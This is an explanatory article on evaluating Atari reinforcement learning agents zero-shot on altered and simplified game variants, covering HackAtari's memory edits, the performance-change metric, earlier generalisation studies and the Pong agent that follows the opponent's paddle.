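# Testing Atari agents on simplified and altered versions of their games

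## What the test is, how variants are made and how a drop is measured

Testing an agent on altered games helps show what it has learned. Researchers first train the agent, a program that picks joystick actions from what it observes, on an ordinary Atari game until it scores well. They then alter the game, let the agent play the altered version without further training, and compare the two scores. The alteration often makes the game easier, for example by stopping moving obstacles or removing enemies. It can also be as small as changing the colour of a car. People who know the original game usually cope with such changes at once, but many agents with excellent scores on the original do not.

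The games come from the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. Researchers run them through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2013. The ALE emulates the console and turns each game into a task for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. At every step the agent receives the screen image and sends back one of up to 18 joystick actions. Its reward is the change in the game's score. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) write in *JAXtari* that the ALE is still the field's primary benchmark. They see an advantage in using games that professional developers wrote for human players, because no researcher could tailor them to a favoured method.

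An agent starts training by acting at random, without being given the game's rules or a list of the objects on the screen. The standard input, which *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) also provides, is the last four screen images, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. A single image would not show which way a ball is moving. A neural network uses these pixels to choose an action, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that choices that led to more points become more likely. Training depends only on points, so it makes no difference whether the agent earns them through the skill the game's designer had in mind.

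Four learning algorithms recur in the experiments:

- DQN (deep Q-network, 2015) estimates, for each possible action, the total reward that will follow it, and takes the action with the highest estimate.
- C51 (2017) works like DQN but estimates a probability distribution over 51 possible totals where DQN estimates a single expected total.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation, 2017) adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly and limits how far any one update can move them.
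- IMPALA (2018) also adjusts action probabilities, but gathers experience from many copies of the game in parallel. The version in the experiments has a more complex network than the other three.

DQN was the first of these agents to play many Atari games well from pixels alone. In 2020 Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues presented Agent57, the first agent to beat the standard human reference score on all 57 games of the usual benchmark.

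Researchers normally test an Atari agent on the same game it has practised for millions of frames, whereas they test an image classifier on pictures that were not in its training data. The main safeguard against rote play is sticky actions, which means that at each step the emulator has a fixed probability of ignoring the agent's new choice and repeating the previous one. The agent therefore cannot succeed by replaying a memorised sequence of moves and has to respond to the screen, but sticky actions do not reveal which part of the screen it responds to. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that testing in the training game hides this, and that Atari research should adopt the held-out tests that are routine elsewhere in machine learning.

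### Why the informative variant is an easier one

These tests are meant to detect shortcuts, which are cues or habits that earn reward in the training game but are not part of the intended task. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) cite an example from CoinRun, a platform game outside the Atari set. The player is supposed to reach a coin, but agents learned to run to the end of the level, which earns the same reward as long as the coin is there. Pong agents have a similar habit of inferring the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. An agent that relies on a shortcut can earn the same score as one with the intended skill as long as the game is unchanged from training.

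Looking inside the agent does not show whether it relies on a shortcut either. The usual tool is an importance map, an image that highlights the parts of the screen that most influence the agent's choice. For a Pong agent, the map highlights the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent attends to everything that matters. In a sense it does, but the map does not show how the agent uses each object. An agent that tracks the ball and one that tracks the opponent could produce much the same map. Researchers therefore change the game itself. If they break the link between the shortcut and the reward but leave the intended task intact, the two kinds of agent should behave differently.

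Any change to the game might break such a link, and the earliest tests used variants that were harder than the original. A lower score on a harder variant could mean either that the agent relied on a shortcut or that it understood the original game but found the variant too difficult. In the 2025 paper, Delfosse and colleagues therefore restrict the argument to simplifications, which they define as changes that let people keep or raise their scores. If people who learned the original game do as well or better on the variant, greater difficulty doesn't explain the agent's lower score.

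Whether a variant counts as a simplification depends on human scores, not on whether its designer removed something from the game. In one-armed Boxing, a variant built by Delfosse and colleagues (2024), the player can punch only with the right arm. PPO agents' scores fell from 90.9 points in the original game to 1.9. Human scores also fell, from an average of 0.6 to −12.8, and this was the only one of the nine tested variants where they did not rise. With as few as three players per game and a spread of 18.8 points in the variant, the human averages are too noisy to show whether the variant is harder, but they are reason enough not to treat the agents' drop as a failure on an easier game.

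Calling a variant a simplification is therefore an empirical claim that needs to be tested with human players. Delfosse and colleagues (2025) did this for one variant of each of 15 games. They labelled the many other variants in their collection on the judgement that people *should* do no worse than in the original game. That judgement is often easy to accept (few would doubt that a road with parked cars is easier to cross than one with traffic), but it is weaker evidence than a measured score.

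### How HackAtari edits a running game

The Atari games' source code is proprietary and the ALE has only the finished game files, so programmers can't change a game by editing the code, as they normally would. HackAtari, a tool from the Technical University of Darmstadt group behind most of this work, instead overwrites the console's working memory while the game runs and leaves the game file unchanged.

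This works because the Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of memory, which have to hold nearly everything that varies during play, such as the positions of objects, their speeds, the remaining lives and the score. Each byte, or cell, holds a number between 0 and 255. In each round, the game program reads the cells, computes the next moment of play, writes the new values back and draws the picture to match, so changing a cell between rounds changes the game.

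First, though, one has to know what each memory cell does. In 2019, Ankesh Anand and colleagues published AtariARI, a wrapper that gives the memory positions of some useful facts, such as the player's position. The OCAtari project extended this into a systematic map. Delfosse and colleagues (2023) began with a simple vision program that finds objects by colour and likely position. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle and the scores share a colour, but only the paddle appears within the playing field. The team let people, random players and DQN agents play while the program logged every object, then looked for correlations between the logged properties and each of the 128 cells. They could also change a cell by hand and see what changed on screen, which is more direct evidence than a correlation.

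Some games pack an object's orientation, category and offset into a single byte, or store positions as offsets from an anchor in a grid. Kangaroo, a platform game, stores part of the player's height as a category code. For more than 40 games, OCAtari translates this data into a readable list of objects with their positions, sizes and colours. The team checked the translation against the vision program over 500 frames of play per game, counting an object as correct if the two methods placed it within five pixels. On seven games the average F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed objects and false detections, was 93.9%. Two neural networks built to discover objects in images reached 77.3% and 31.5% on the same games. Reading objects from memory was also about 50 times faster than finding them in the picture. Researchers now use OCAtari to supply object-centric agents, which receive objects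 instead of raw pixels, and to find where to make changes when they build variants.

Freeway is the clearest example of an edit. The player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic, and a car that hits the chicken knocks it back. Delfosse and colleagues (2024) give the steps:

1. From the map they take the cells for the cars' colours, numbers 77 to 86.
2. They write 0 into each of these cells, and all the cars turn black. The traffic moves as before.
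3. For a different variant they take the cells that govern the cars' movement, numbers 33 to 43, and write the same value into all of them. The cars now drive at one speed, lined up in a column.
4. The emulator draws the next frame from the altered memory, and the agent receives that frame as it would any other.

The two edits can also be combined, which gives black cars in a column. The trained agent's network stays the same throughout.

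Pong stores the position of the opponent's paddle twice, in cells 21 and 50. Only a change to cell 21 moves the paddle, because the program does not use the value in cell 50 and overwrites it at the next step. Correlation would pick out both cells, so finding the right one requires testing by hand. Some edits also depend on the state of play. In the Lazy Enemy variant of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The tool reads the ball's horizontal speed at every step and, whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, writes the opponent's previous vertical position back into memory. The opponent moves normally again once the agent has hit the ball.

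HackAtari changes games in three ways. It can overwrite memory cells at every step, as it does in Pong or when it has to keep an enemy from appearing. It can edit memory once when a new game begins, which is enough to load a different maze or place the player somewhere else. It can also leave the memory alone and change the agent's reward. The memory edits add almost no running time, so researchers can also train agents on the variants about as fast as on the original games.

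An edited game might be broken in a way its makers overlooked, so the 2024 team trained new PPO and C51 agents directly on several variants to see whether they improved. In one-armed Boxing, PPO agents that trained with one arm reached 82.2 points, so the variant is playable and the 1.9 points scored by agents trained with two arms reflect what those agents had learned. But in two of the nine variants, PPO agents never scored a point even after training on them, although people did very well in both.

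Memory editing also cannot change anything that is fixed in the game file and not held in working memory. Delfosse and colleagues (2026) give the ladders in Kangaroo as an example when they explain why they rebuilt Atari games from scratch. They add that memory edits mostly cancel parts of a game's behaviour. HackAtari is therefore much better at removing things from a game than at adding them, which suits a test based on simplifications.

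### Four kinds of change

The 2024 paper sorts the variants into four kinds, partly by what changes and partly by the use that the researchers had in mind.

| Kind | What the edit alters | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Colours on the screen | Black cars in Freeway; new colours for the fighters in Boxing |
| Dynamics | How objects move, or the layout of a level | A drifting ball in Breakout and Tennis; gravity in Boxing; another maze in Ms. Pac-Man |
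| Curriculum | The number of skills that the game demands at once | Stopped cars in Freeway; Seaquest with unlimited oxygen; Kangaroo without monkeys and coconuts |
| Reward | What earns points | More reward for rescuing divers in Seaquest; less for punching monkeys in Kangaroo |

If a game keeps its colours in memory, an edit like the one described for Freeway is enough to change its appearance. Otherwise, HackAtari can replace colours in the finished image, pixel value by pixel value. This second method works in any game but takes much more computation, so HackAtari's makers recommend it for testing and not for training.

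Researchers first used curriculum variants to teach agents one skill at a time. In the 2024 experiments, C51 agents failed to learn Freeway without frame skipping, the usual practice of letting an agent choose an action only every few frames. They failed because a player that moves at random hardly ever crosses all ten lanes, so it hardly ever sees a reward. The team then trained a C51 agent without frame skipping for 7 million steps with stopped cars, where it learned that reaching the top earns a reward, and for 3 million steps with traffic, where it learned to avoid the cars. The stopped-car variant later became a test of whether an agent that has mastered moving traffic can also cross when the cars are stopped, which should be trivial for it.

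Reward variants do not suit this test, because a trained agent whose network no longer changes receives only images. A new scoring rule changes the final score but not how the agent plays. These variants make sense for training, which is how the 2024 team used them. In Seaquest, a submarine game that gives points for shooting enemies but not for saving divers, the team had a language model write a reward function for rescues, and PPO agents were able to learn from it.

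In 2024 HackAtari contained 50 variants of 16 games. By the 2025 paper it had grown to more than 224 variants of more than 33 games, including the difficulty settings that the ALE itself offers for some titles. The first paper presented the tool as an aid to robust and continual learning, with both harder and easier versions. In the second, Delfosse and colleagues describe most of the variants as simplifications and use them to test whether agents that score well have learned the intended skills.

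### From scores to a performance change

Researchers call the test zero-shot when the agent gets no training on the variant. In the 2025 experiments, the agents had first trained for 200 million frames on the original game, about 39 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. They chose an action every fourth frame, and the sticky-action probability was 0.25. The team trained the PPO agents and one group of object-centric agents themselves and took most of the others from public repositories, so comparisons between algorithms may reflect differences in training. Comparing the same agent's scores in the original and the variant avoids this problem, and the argument about shortcuts relies only on that comparison.

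Each agent then played 30 episodes (complete games) of each game. The paper's appendix describes these as ten episodes for each of three seeds, the starting values for a run's random numbers, but a figure caption gives 30 evaluations for each of three trained agents, which would make 90. The researchers acknowledge that their resources limited the evaluation. Thirty episodes are plenty to detect that a score has collapsed, but a difference of a few per cent between two agents is weak evidence that one is better.

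Raw scores are useless for comparisons across games, since a good result is around 20 in Pong and in the thousands in Ms. Pac-Man. The usual remedy is the human-normalised score:

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{s_{\text{agent}} - s_{\text{random}}}{s_{\text{human}} - s_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's average score, $s_{\text{random}}$ that of a player who presses buttons at random, and $s_{\text{human}}$ that of a reference human. Random play therefore has a normalised score of 0 and the human a score of 1. If random play earns 100 points and the human 1,100, an agent with 2,100 points has a human-normalised score of 2. For the variants, Delfosse and colleagues measured random play again but took expert scores from the Agent57 work, where the experts had played only the original games. A score of 1 on a variant therefore means that the agent is as far above random play as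 an expert was in the original game, and it doesn't account for how an expert would do on the variant.

The second measure leaves people out and compares the agent with itself. The 2025 paper calls it performance drop, which is confusing because a drop has a negative sign; the later name, performance change, is clearer:

$$\text{PC} = \frac{s_{\text{variant}} - r_{\text{variant}}}{s_{\text{original}} - r_{\text{original}}} - 1$$

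Here $s$ is the agent's score and $r$ is the score of random play in the same version of the game. A value of 0 means the agent kept its whole advantage over random play, and −100% means it lost all of it. The value falls below −100% if the agent does worse than random play in the variant, and it has no upper limit.

Subtracting the random-play score matters because an easier game also raises the score of random play. For example, if random play earns 100 points in a game and 300 in its variant, and an agent goes from 1,000 to 1,100, the agent's raw score has risen by 10%. But its advantage over random play has shrunk from 900 to 800, a performance change of −11%. The formula is unreliable when the agent barely beat random play in the original, because the denominator is then close to zero and small chance differences in score produce enormous percentages. The subtraction also doesn't correct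 for a variant that removes things worth points, in which even perfect play might earn less than before.

Pong makes a convenient worked example, because its scale is the same in both versions. The first side to reach 21 points wins, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so that it runs from −21 to 21. In the 2025 experiments PPO agents averaged about 18 in the original game and about −15 against the Lazy Enemy. In terms of a single game, a win by 21 to 3 has become a loss by 6 to 21. Random play averaged −20.62 in both versions. The calculation is:

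- advantage over random play in the original: 18 − (−20.62) = 38.62
- advantage over random play in the variant: −15 − (−20.62) = 5.62
- performance change: 5.62 / 38.62 − 1 ≈ −0.85, or −85%

Without subtracting the random-play score, one would divide a fall of 33 points by a starting score of 18 and report a loss of 183%, which is meaningless on a scale that includes negative numbers. The exact baseline matters much less. The result is −87% with random-play scores of −20.7 in the original, from the Agent57 work, and −20.1 in the variant, from the 2024 HackAtari paper. The choice of agents matters more than the exact baseline. Delfosse and colleagues (2024) trained their PPO agents for only 10 million frames, and the agents' scores fell from 16.0 to −12.6, a change of about −80% with the same two baselines.

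To summarize results across many games, the 2025 team used the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. They report it with a 95% confidence interval. For eight invented performance changes of −100, −95, −90, −85, −60, −20, 0 and +300%, the ordinary mean is about −19%, because the one large improvement offsets most of the losses, whereas the interquartile mean is about −64%. However, the interquartile mean leaves out the extremes, and a variant on which an agent loses everything is one of the more interesting results the test can produce. The results for single games are therefore at least as useful as the average for studying shortcuts.

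## Earlier tests on altered games, 2017 to 2020

Researchers were altering Atari games several years before HackAtari existed. They wanted to know whether agents generalise, meaning whether they can cope with situations they did not meet in training. For this, a harder or merely different game seemed as useful as an easier one.

### Aiming in Breakout

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) used altered versions of the game to compare two kinds of agent. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic, 2016), a leading method at the time, learns directly which actions to take. The Schema Network, introduced in the paper, learns the game's rules of cause and effect and plans with them. Each rule, or schema, is a set of conditions that together predict an effect. For instance,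 a ball next to a brick of a certain colour may predict a reward. To choose an action, the program picks a reward that seems reachable and works backwards through the rules to find actions that would produce it.

The team trained A3C for 200,000 frames on ordinary Breakout and the Schema Networks for 100,000 frames on a smaller version. Both then played four variants without further training. Some A3C agents saw only the image, while others also received labels for the objects in it.

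| Variant | A3C, image only | A3C, image and labels | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| One group of bricks that moves after each hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to keep in play, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The Schema Networks averaged 36.33 in ordinary Breakout, so raising the paddle did not lower their score. Kansky and colleagues concluded that A3C had not learned that its actions control the paddle and that the paddle controls the ball. The scores are weak evidence for this, because the paper gives no A3C score for ordinary Breakout to compare them with. The A3C agents also trained for only a thousandth of the usual 200 million frames, so they may have been poor at ordinary Breakout too. Their averages include only the best two of five training runs.

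A second experiment is more convincing because both kinds of agent trained until their scores levelled off. During training, the bricks were randomly positioned, and six colours added a point while two subtracted one. In the test, all the bricks that added points were in one half of the wall and all those that subtracted points were in the other. The Schema Networks averaged 5.77 points. A3C averaged −3.80 from images alone and 1.55 with object labels, and did not favour the half that added points.

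*ToyBox* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) tested a more specific claim about aiming. DQN's developers had suggested in 2015 that a high-scoring agent learns to tunnel through the bricks so that the ball gets behind the wall and destroys many from above. Foley and colleagues wrote their own version of Breakout, which they could pause, edit and resume at any point. They trained one PPO agent for 10 million steps, which averaged 407 points, and another for 50 million, which averaged 777. Clearing both levels earns 864 points.

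For each brick on the board, Foley and colleagues removed all the others in its column, which left a tunnel one brick short of completion. Each agent had one life and four minutes of game time to hit that brick, and the team ran 30 trials. An agent that digs tunnels on purpose should finish this one quickly wherever it is. But whatever the board looked like, the agent with less training tended to send the ball to the right side of the screen, and the other tended to send it to the centre column. The median time to hit the last brick ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending on its position. The team therefore rejected the idea that the agents seek out tunnels. An agent can clear most of the wall by reliably returning the ball without aiming, so a high score isn't evidence that it plans.

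The same agents coped well with ball launch angles they might never have seen. The agent with more training cleared the level at least once from every angle except the horizontal, at which the ball never reaches the paddle or the bricks. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) reported the same pattern after testing 72 launch angles and repeating the tunnel test. These agents could return the ball in a fairly wide range of situations but had little ability to aim it.

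### Sticky actions and the games' own settings

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) introduced two changes to the ALE. They tested the first, sticky actions, on the Brute, a program that records the action sequences it has tried and repeats the best one with occasional random departures. Without sticky actions, the Brute scored 6,909 points in Asterix and 1,432 in Space Invaders, about twice DQN's 3,501 and 673. With a sticky-action probability of 25%, the Brute's scores fell to 308 and 148, while DQN's barely changed (3,123 and 687).

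Machado and colleagues designed sticky actions so that the games would not become harder for an agent that responds to the screen. The later simplifications follow the same reasoning. However, the team trained and tested each algorithm under the same conditions, so the result shows what the algorithms can learn, but not how a trained agent reacts when its game changes.

The second change gave researchers access to the games' alternative modes and difficulty levels. Players could select these with switches on the Atari console, but the ALE had offered only the default settings. The new version supports 414 combinations of mode and difficulty across 48 games, all created by the games' original designers rather than by researchers.

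Farebrother, Machado and Bowling published the first results on these settings in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018). They trained DQN for 50 million frames in the default setting of four games, then tested it for 100 episodes in each of nine other settings and averaged the results over five training runs. For comparison, they also trained new agents directly in each setting.

| Game and default score | Change | Moved from default | Moved, with regularisation | Trained in the variant |
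|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, 31.4 | More and faster vehicles | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| | The same, and a collision sends the chicken back to the start | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| | Some cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 |
| Hero, 9,034.4 | Game starts at level 5 | 82.1 | 116.8 | 1,425.2 |
| | Game starts at a later level still | 33.9 | 30.0 | 326.1 |
| Breakout, 72.5 | Bricks invisible until hit | 43.4 | 31.0 | 67.6 |
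| Space Invaders, 698.8 | Shields move from side to side | 258.9 | 456.0 | 753.6 |
| | The same, and the player's ship is wider | 140.4 | 146.0 | 698.5 |
| | Aliens invisible until hit | 179.0 | 290.0 | 518.0 |

Farebrother and colleagues point out that a sensible player in any version of Freeway goes up and avoids the cars. DQN does not seem to have learned this. In the first of the busier settings, it almost never crossed the road, while a baseline that repeats a single action, presumably up, scored 5.0. Heavier traffic can't fully explain DQN's failure, since a baseline that ignored the traffic did better. The team also tested copies of the network saved every 500,000 frames during training. In the busier settings, scores rose at first, then fell as the agent continued training on the default game. The researchers interpreted this as overfitting, meaning that the network had adapted to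 details of the default game that do not carry over to other versions.

They then tried two standard remedies for overfitting, known as regularisation. One adds a penalty for large network weights to the error that DQN minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{DQN}} + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. The team set $\lambda$ to 0.0001. The other remedy, dropout, switches off a random 5 or 10% of the units in most layers at each training step, so that the network cannot depend on just a few units.

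Regularisation recovered part of the loss in all three Freeway settings. It may also have helped in Space Invaders with moving shields, but the standard deviation across the five runs there was 221 points. It lowered scores in the default games, from 31.4 to 25.9 in Freeway and from 72.5 to 34.1 in Breakout. With invisible bricks, the regularised Breakout agent kept 91% of its raw score and the ordinary agent kept 60%. The ordinary agent still scored higher in both versions, so an agent with a smaller drop can be the worse player.

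The benefit was much larger when the agents could keep learning. After another 50 million frames of training in the first of the busier Freeway settings, the regularised agent reached 25.4, while a new agent reached 7.5 after 100 million frames there. Farebrother and colleagues concluded that regularisation mainly helps a network adapt to a new setting, and does not by itself let the agent play well there immediately.

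### New backgrounds and unvisited states

*Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Pineau, 2018) kept the rules of 16 games but replaced their black backgrounds with videos of driving cars, and in four of the games also tried random noise. The agents used DQN, PPO and two methods related to PPO. With video, they failed completely in some games and lost little in others. In the maze game Amidar, PPO did nearly as well with noise as with a black background but far worse with video. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, none of the methods learned to play well with noise or video. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the algorithms still struggled to make sense of complex images. Their agents had trained on the new backgrounds from the start, so a low score meant that an agent had failed to learn the game, not that it had relied on a cue from the original.

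The experiments of Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to the later simplification tests. In Amidar, the player walks along the lines of a grid, earns points for each line segment on the first visit and has to avoid five enemies. The team divided the game's possible states by how an agent could get there:

- On-policy states come up when the agent plays as it has learned to.
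- Off-policy states could come up if it played differently.
- Unreachable states obey the game's rules, but no sequence of actions leads to them from the normal start.

An ordinary test covers only on-policy states, which are those an agent reaches by following its own policy. Witty and colleagues were most interested in unreachable states, because an agent cannot have met them in training. They built their own version of Amidar and made one of five changes before play began: removing one to four enemies, moving one enemy along its path, adding a line segment, marking one to four segments as already visited, or starting the player somewhere else.

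In one example, marking a single segment as visited cut a DQN agent's reward by an order of magnitude. Visited segments and new starting positions caused the worst failures. The agent mostly stood still, and often an episode ended before it had completed a single segment. Its estimates of future reward were about right on average in the normal game but always too high in the off-policy and unreachable states.

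A likely reason is that the agent had seen very little variety. The player always starts in the same place and the enemies follow a fixed timetable, so an agent can score well by learning one route. Tosch and colleagues note that an enemy moved by hand jumps back to its timetable at the next step, so they had to write new movement rules before they could test whether agents avoid enemies. Witty and colleagues' other results fit this explanation, since agents that began every training episode with 50 random actions scored almost twice as high across the five changes.

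### Which of the altered games were harder

None of these studies measured how people scored on the altered games, so sorting them by difficulty is a matter of judgement.

| Likely effect on a person who knows the game | Variants |
|---|---|
| Harder | Three balls or a middle wall in Breakout; busier Freeway; later levels of Hero; invisible bricks or aliens; a wider ship; video backgrounds |
| Different, but not clearly harder | Moving bricks or new launch angles in Breakout; moving shields in Space Invaders; an added segment or a new start in Amidar |
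| About the same or easier | Raised paddle or nearly finished tunnel in Breakout; visited segments or fewer enemies in Amidar |

An agent might do worse on a harder variant because it had learned a shortcut, because the variant is more difficult, or because it adapts slowly to anything new. In Hero, for example, the DQN agents usually reached level 3 or 4 of the default game, and the variant starts at level 5. Farebrother and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised routes, because level 5 adds few new elements. But a person who had never got past level 4 might also do badly there.

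Training a new agent in the variant gives some idea of how hard the variant is. In Space Invaders with moving shields, new agents scored 753.6, slightly more than the 698.8 in the default setting. The variant is evidently no harder for DQN to learn, so the fall to 258.9 needs another explanation. But this measures how hard a game is to learn, which can differ greatly from how hard it is to play. When Witty and colleagues trained a new agent on Amidar with enemies removed, it scored only 14% of what the original agent scored in the normal game. Removing the enemies should make the game easier for a person, so the low score probably comes from a problem in training.

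The near-simplifications avoid this problem. Marking up to four of Amidar's 88 segments as visited brings the player closer to finishing the level and removes only a small share of the available points. A person would hardly notice the change, so if an agent stands still, it is not because the game became harder. The agent may have depended on a particular cue, or the board may have been too unfamiliar for it to respond sensibly. Witty and colleagues found that the network's internal activity in these states was far from anything it had produced in training, which fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first. To separate the two, researchers need a specific guess about which cue the agent uses and a variant that changes that cue and as little else as possible.

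## The Pong agent that watches its opponent

Researchers have come closest to this standard in Pong. They guess that the agent's cue is the height of the opponent's paddle, and they have two variants of the game that remove this cue without changing the agent's task.

In Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down near its edge of the screen and tries to get the ball past the other. The agent controls the right paddle, and the game's own program controls the left. The program moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, with a small delay. It does this even while the ball is moving towards the agent, so its paddle is almost always at about the height of the ball. An agent that keeps its own paddle level with the opponent's will therefore usually be in the right place when the ball arrives, even if it ignores the ball's height.

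Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how closely the two heights agree. They let a random player run for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line describes the relationship, was 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit. Spearman's coefficient, which compares only the rank order of the heights, was 0.995. Kendall's coefficient, which is based on how often both objects moved in the same direction between any two recorded moments, was lower, at 0.964. This means they did so in about 98% of pairs of moments.

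A random player loses nearly every point, so its games differ from those of a strong agent. A strong agent wins by sending the ball where the opponent can't reach it, and at those moments the opponent's paddle and the ball are at different heights. This probably matters little for the shortcut, because the agent needs to know the ball's height while the ball is coming towards it, and the opponent can follow the ball then.

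The ball also flickers on the screen, and Delfosse and colleagues suggest that this makes the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide than the ball. This explanation may not apply to the agents in which they first noticed the habit, because those agents received object positions from the console's memory rather than the screen image.

### How a decision tree revealed the habit

The agents in question are SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), which the team designed so that people could read their decisions. A concept bottleneck is a stage at which a program has to express what it has observed in terms that a person understands, such as "height of the ball". Later stages receive only those terms. A SCoBot has several stages:

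1. It turns the screen into a list of objects with their properties, including position, previous position, size and colour. In the experiments OCAtari supplied this list.
2. It calculates relations from the list, using functions that people chose in advance. Examples are the distance between two objects along one axis and the speed of an object.
3. During training, a small neural network with two layers of 64 units learns from these numbers which action to take. The learning algorithm is PPO.
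4. After training, an algorithm named VIPER converts the network into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers. The tree then plays in place of the network.

The whole agent is a chain of functions:

$$\pi(s) = \rho(\mu(\omega(s)))$$

Here $s$ is the sequence of recent screen images, $\omega$ finds the objects, $\mu$ calculates the relations and $\rho$ picks the action. An ordinary deep agent goes from $s$ to an action in a single network whose intermediate numbers have no agreed meaning. Following the questions down the tree explains a SCoBot's action. In a skiing game, for example, one branch steers right if the player is more than 15 pixels from the left flag.

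The team trained SCoBots and ordinary PPO agents for 20 million frames, with three training runs of each. In Pong, the SCoBots averaged 17.2 points and the ordinary agents 16.4, with no sign of a problem in the scores. But when the researchers traced a SCoBot's decision in one Pong position, they found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent seemed to be largely ignoring the ball. The researchers examined the opponent's movements only after this finding, and discovered that the opponent follows the ball.

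The path through the tree at one moment is a good source of a hypothesis but limited evidence for it, because the tree might use information about the ball at other moments. It also applies only to SCoBots. An agent that learns from pixels has no tree to read and might have learned something different from the same game. To test the hypothesis, the team had to change the opponent and observe how both kinds of agent behaved.

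### Hiding the opponent and making it stand still

In the first variant, the opponent is invisible but plays as usual. A person could still return the ball by watching it. Delfosse and colleagues tested SCoBots and deep PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong, and the scores of both fell to about the level of random play. Several DQN agents failed in much the same way. One had easily beaten the opponent in the original game but could not return the ball once the opponent was invisible.

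This is strong evidence that the agents depend on seeing the opponent, but it doesn't establish what they use it for. Every training image contained two paddles, and a network may respond badly to any unfamiliar image, including one with a single paddle. The Lazy Enemy variant reduces this problem by keeping the opponent on screen and holding it still only while the ball travels towards the agent.

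The variant should be no harder than the original for an agent that tracks the ball. The ball flies towards the agent as before, and the opponent may be easier to beat because it has to start its next move from where it last stood, not from the ball's current height. An agent that tracks the opponent will line up its paddle with the opponent's motionless one and miss most balls that arrive at a different height. The images are still somewhat unfamiliar, since the ball and the opponent were rarely far apart in training, but each object looks the same and either moves as before or stands still.

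In 2025, Delfosse and colleagues tested six deep agents on Lazy Enemy. Two of them are further variations on DQN. MDQN (Munchausen DQN) changes the rewards it learns from, which makes training more stable, and i-DQN (iterated DQN) learns a sequence of estimates, each of which serves as the target for the next. The table gives interquartile means with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column shows the performance change calculated from these scores, with random play scoring −20.62 in both versions.

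| Agent | Original Pong | Lazy Enemy | Performance change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 [17, 19] | −15 [−17, −12] | −86% |
| C51 | 5 [4, 6] | −13 [−15, −8] | −70% |
| PPO | 18 [14, 19] | −15 [−17, −13] | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 [7, 11] | 6 [1, 10] | −10% |
| i-DQN | 19 [19, 20] | −18 [−19, −17] | −93% |
| MDQN | 20 [18, 20] | −16 [−18, −12] | −89% |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily, as their scores fell by 18 to 37 points. For those five, the confidence intervals are so far apart that the small number of test games can't explain the difference. They still scored above random play, which makes sense if they copy the opponent's height, because a ball that flies nearly level will still hit a paddle at that height.

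We would expect the scores to fall if the agents copy the opponent's height, but an agent that moved erratically because the positions were unusual could score just as badly. The scores don't include where the agents moved their paddles. Logging the heights of both paddles would allow a direct check, because an agent that copies the opponent's height should bring its paddle to rest level with the motionless opponent.

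### Comparing the agents with people

The earlier HackAtari experiments included people and agents that had trained on the variant itself. Delfosse and colleagues reported averages with standard deviations.

| Player | Original Pong | Lazy Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on the original | 16.0 ± 3.4 | −12.6 ± 2.4 |
| PPO, trained on Lazy Enemy | not reported | 18.1 ± 4.4 |
| People, who practised on the original | −13.7 ± 2.3 | −12.2 ± 6.4 |
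| Random play | not reported | −20.1 ± 0.4 |

On Lazy Enemy, the PPO agents trained on the original game scored −12.6, about the same as people, who scored −12.2. The evidence for a shortcut is that the agents' scores fell by nearly 29 points from the original game to the variant, while people's scores stayed roughly the same.

The human result is weaker than it looks, however. There may have been as few as three players, and their average rose by only 1.5 points, while individual scores in the variant varied by much more than that. The players were also poor at Pong. Their starting average of −13.7 was only about seven points above the lowest possible score, whereas the agents had almost 37 points to lose. Players near 14.6, the human reference score researchers normally use for Pong, would make a fairer comparison. The 2025 study has somewhat better data, with at least eight people per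 game. Delfosse and colleagues found that people's scores fell in only two of its 15 games, and Pong was not one of them.

The score of 18.1 is more informative than the human scores. It shows that Lazy Enemy is not too hard for a PPO agent. It also shows that agents can track the flickering ball. The opponent stands still while the ball approaches them, so these agents could not have read the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. They must have tracked the ball itself, well enough to win easily. The ball is evidently visible enough for a network to learn from, so agents that train on the original game could learn to track it too, but they don't need to.

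### Why importance maps missed the problem

Delfosse and colleagues made importance maps for their PPO and DQN agents, but the maps did not reveal the shortcut because they highlighted all three moving objects.

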